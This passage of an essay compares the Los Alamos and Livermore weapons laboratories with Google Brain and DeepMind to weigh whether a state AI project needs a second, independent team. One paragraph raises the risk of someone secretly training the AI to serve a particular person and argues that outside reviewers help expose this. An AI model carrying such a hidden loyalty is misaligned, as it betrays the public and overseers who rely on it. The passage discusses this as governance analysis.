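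During the Cold War the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions. The National Academies credit the rivalry with making hydrogen bombs small and light enough for submarine missiles, and with safer designs, including explosives much harder to set off by accident. The Academies' committee drew on discussions with laboratory staff and its members' own experience, so it was probably inclined to favor the system. Nobody can say what a single laboratory would have designed.

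Comparing warheads was also much easier than comparing frontier models. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, or about 22 a year, and each produced a fairly clear result. There were many types of warhead, so a laboratory that lost one competition could enter the next. These conditions are close to the ones Nelson set out, but an AI lab with one or two big runs a year lacks them.

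### Reviewing each other's designs

When the laboratories could still test their weapons, they reviewed each other's work only occasionally, usually after a failed test. Livermore had developed and begun testing a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to produce beams of x-rays, and in an important review Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, Los Alamos and Livermore have relied much more on checking each other's calculations and on small experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Under the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, separate teams assess the same weapons using their own methods. The National Academies recommended that both laboratories keep independent design capabilities for this purpose, because a useful reviewer has to be able to design a weapon. Los Alamos says its ties with Livermore are closer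 than ever, and gives the lack of testing as a reason.

Competition between the two laboratories has weakened. By 2015 they had held no full design competition since nuclear testing stopped, and the National Academies expected that within about a decade neither would have any staff who had designed a weapon and seen it explode. The rivalry that justified Livermore in 1952 had largely gone, along with the Soviet Union, but the government still had two laboratories. An outside rival therefore explains Livermore's founding better than its survival.

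A later contest went badly. In the mid-2000s teams from both laboratories designed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the government hoped to certify without a nuclear test. Livermore's design won, and its team planned to add the best features of the Los Alamos design, according to World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead*. But the study caused deep resentment, because the government saw the final designs before each laboratory's experts could criticise the other's or answer criticism of their own. The National Academies recommended that in future the government write down its requirements and selection criteria before work starts, and hold the mutual review before it sees the results. (Congress later stopped funding the warhead.)

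### The attempts to merge them

Officials had begun discussing a merger of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore by the time nuclear testing stopped. In 1992, Victor Rezendes of the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, testified to Congress about options for combining the laboratories' research, development and testing. His testimony, *Issues Surrounding Consolidating Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories*, stressed the need to preserve competition and peer review.

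The most serious attempt came in February 1995. A panel under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, advised the energy secretary to move Livermore's weapons design work to Los Alamos over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Not Just a Question of Welfare for Scientists*. A milder summary of the report has Livermore keeping its design skills but giving up its work on nuclear materials, which would still have shrunk the lab. The newspaper expected the debate to be as much political as scientific, partly because California's economy was at stake.

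That September, President Clinton, who had decided to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, declared all three weapons laboratories essential. By December, *The Los Alamos, Sandia, and Livermore Laboratories*, a Department of Energy publication, was promoting collaboration among them.

A task force under David Overskei reviewed the weapons complex again in 2005 and took no position on merging the laboratories. The Washington Monthly reported that some members privately favoured a merger, which would almost certainly have closed Livermore, the smaller of the two. One person told the magazine that the way to find out what was wrong with a Los Alamos facility was to ask people at Livermore. By 2012 the government had removed from Livermore the nuclear materials that needed the tightest security, but it left the design work there.

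The survival of both laboratories doesn't prove that the second was worth its cost. The political support that saved Livermore would probably have done so even if its designs had been poor. Greg Mello (2014), a long-standing critic of the laboratories, told a commission reviewing them that they were substantially redundant. He approved of peer review but thought paying for so much overlap encouraged the laboratories to invent new missions for themselves.

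### What kept the second laboratory alive

The two laboratories had four protections that Brain and DeepMind lacked or had only in a weak form.

| Arrangement | Los Alamos and Livermore | Brain and DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | Public money for each, of similar size by 1995 | DeepMind had its own place in Alphabet's accounts until early 2023, but both labs used Google's chips |
| Separate chains of command | A director and a Sandia partner for each | A leader for each, both under one chief executive |
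| Standing need for independent review | Strong, especially after nuclear testing stopped | None that Alphabet recognised |
| Political sponsors | The Air Force, members of Congress and California's interests | Nobody outside the company |

The first two rows are more alike than they look. In 1995 Los Alamos had a budget of $1.07bn and Livermore $965m (Physics Today, 1995), and DeepMind also had substantial money of its own. The University of California managed both weapons laboratories for decades, so their chains of command met at one employer, much as Brain's and DeepMind's met at Alphabet.

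The important difference between DeepMind and Livermore was who could remove their protections. Pichai could merge DeepMind with Brain without asking anybody outside the company, but an energy secretary who wanted to close Livermore had to persuade the president and Congress, including the members from California. Separate budgets and directors protected Livermore because removing them required the agreement of people who wanted the laboratory to exist.

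A state AI project could easily acquire sponsors of this kind, since each member government would be one. It would also need independent review more than Google did. Forethought's 2024 essay points out that with only one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose malpractice or notice if somebody had secretly trained the AI to serve a particular person. Companies learn a lot about their models from customers and competitors. A project with a monopoly would get less of this feedback, so a second team might be its best source of criticism.

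A second team can also make things worse, because it adds another chance of building a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose each team independently has a 5% chance of building one. With two teams, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. If each team reviews the other's work and catches half of the dangerous models in time, the chance that one goes uncaught is about 5%, the same as with a single team and no outside review. A second frontier team therefore reduces the overall risk only if the teams catch more than about half of each other's dangerous models, and nobody knows whether they would.

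A smaller second team might be the better choice. With a tenth of the compute, it would trail far behind the main team but barely slow it down. Its staff would still train models, so they would keep the skills that the weapons laboratories are afraid of losing, and the team would be less likely to build something dangerous first. Its reviewers would probably find many errors in the main team's recipe but could miss problems that appear only at the largest scale. The main team would have every reason to ask for the second team's chips, so the project's founders would have to give it a budget and a sponsor that the main team's director couldn't overrule.
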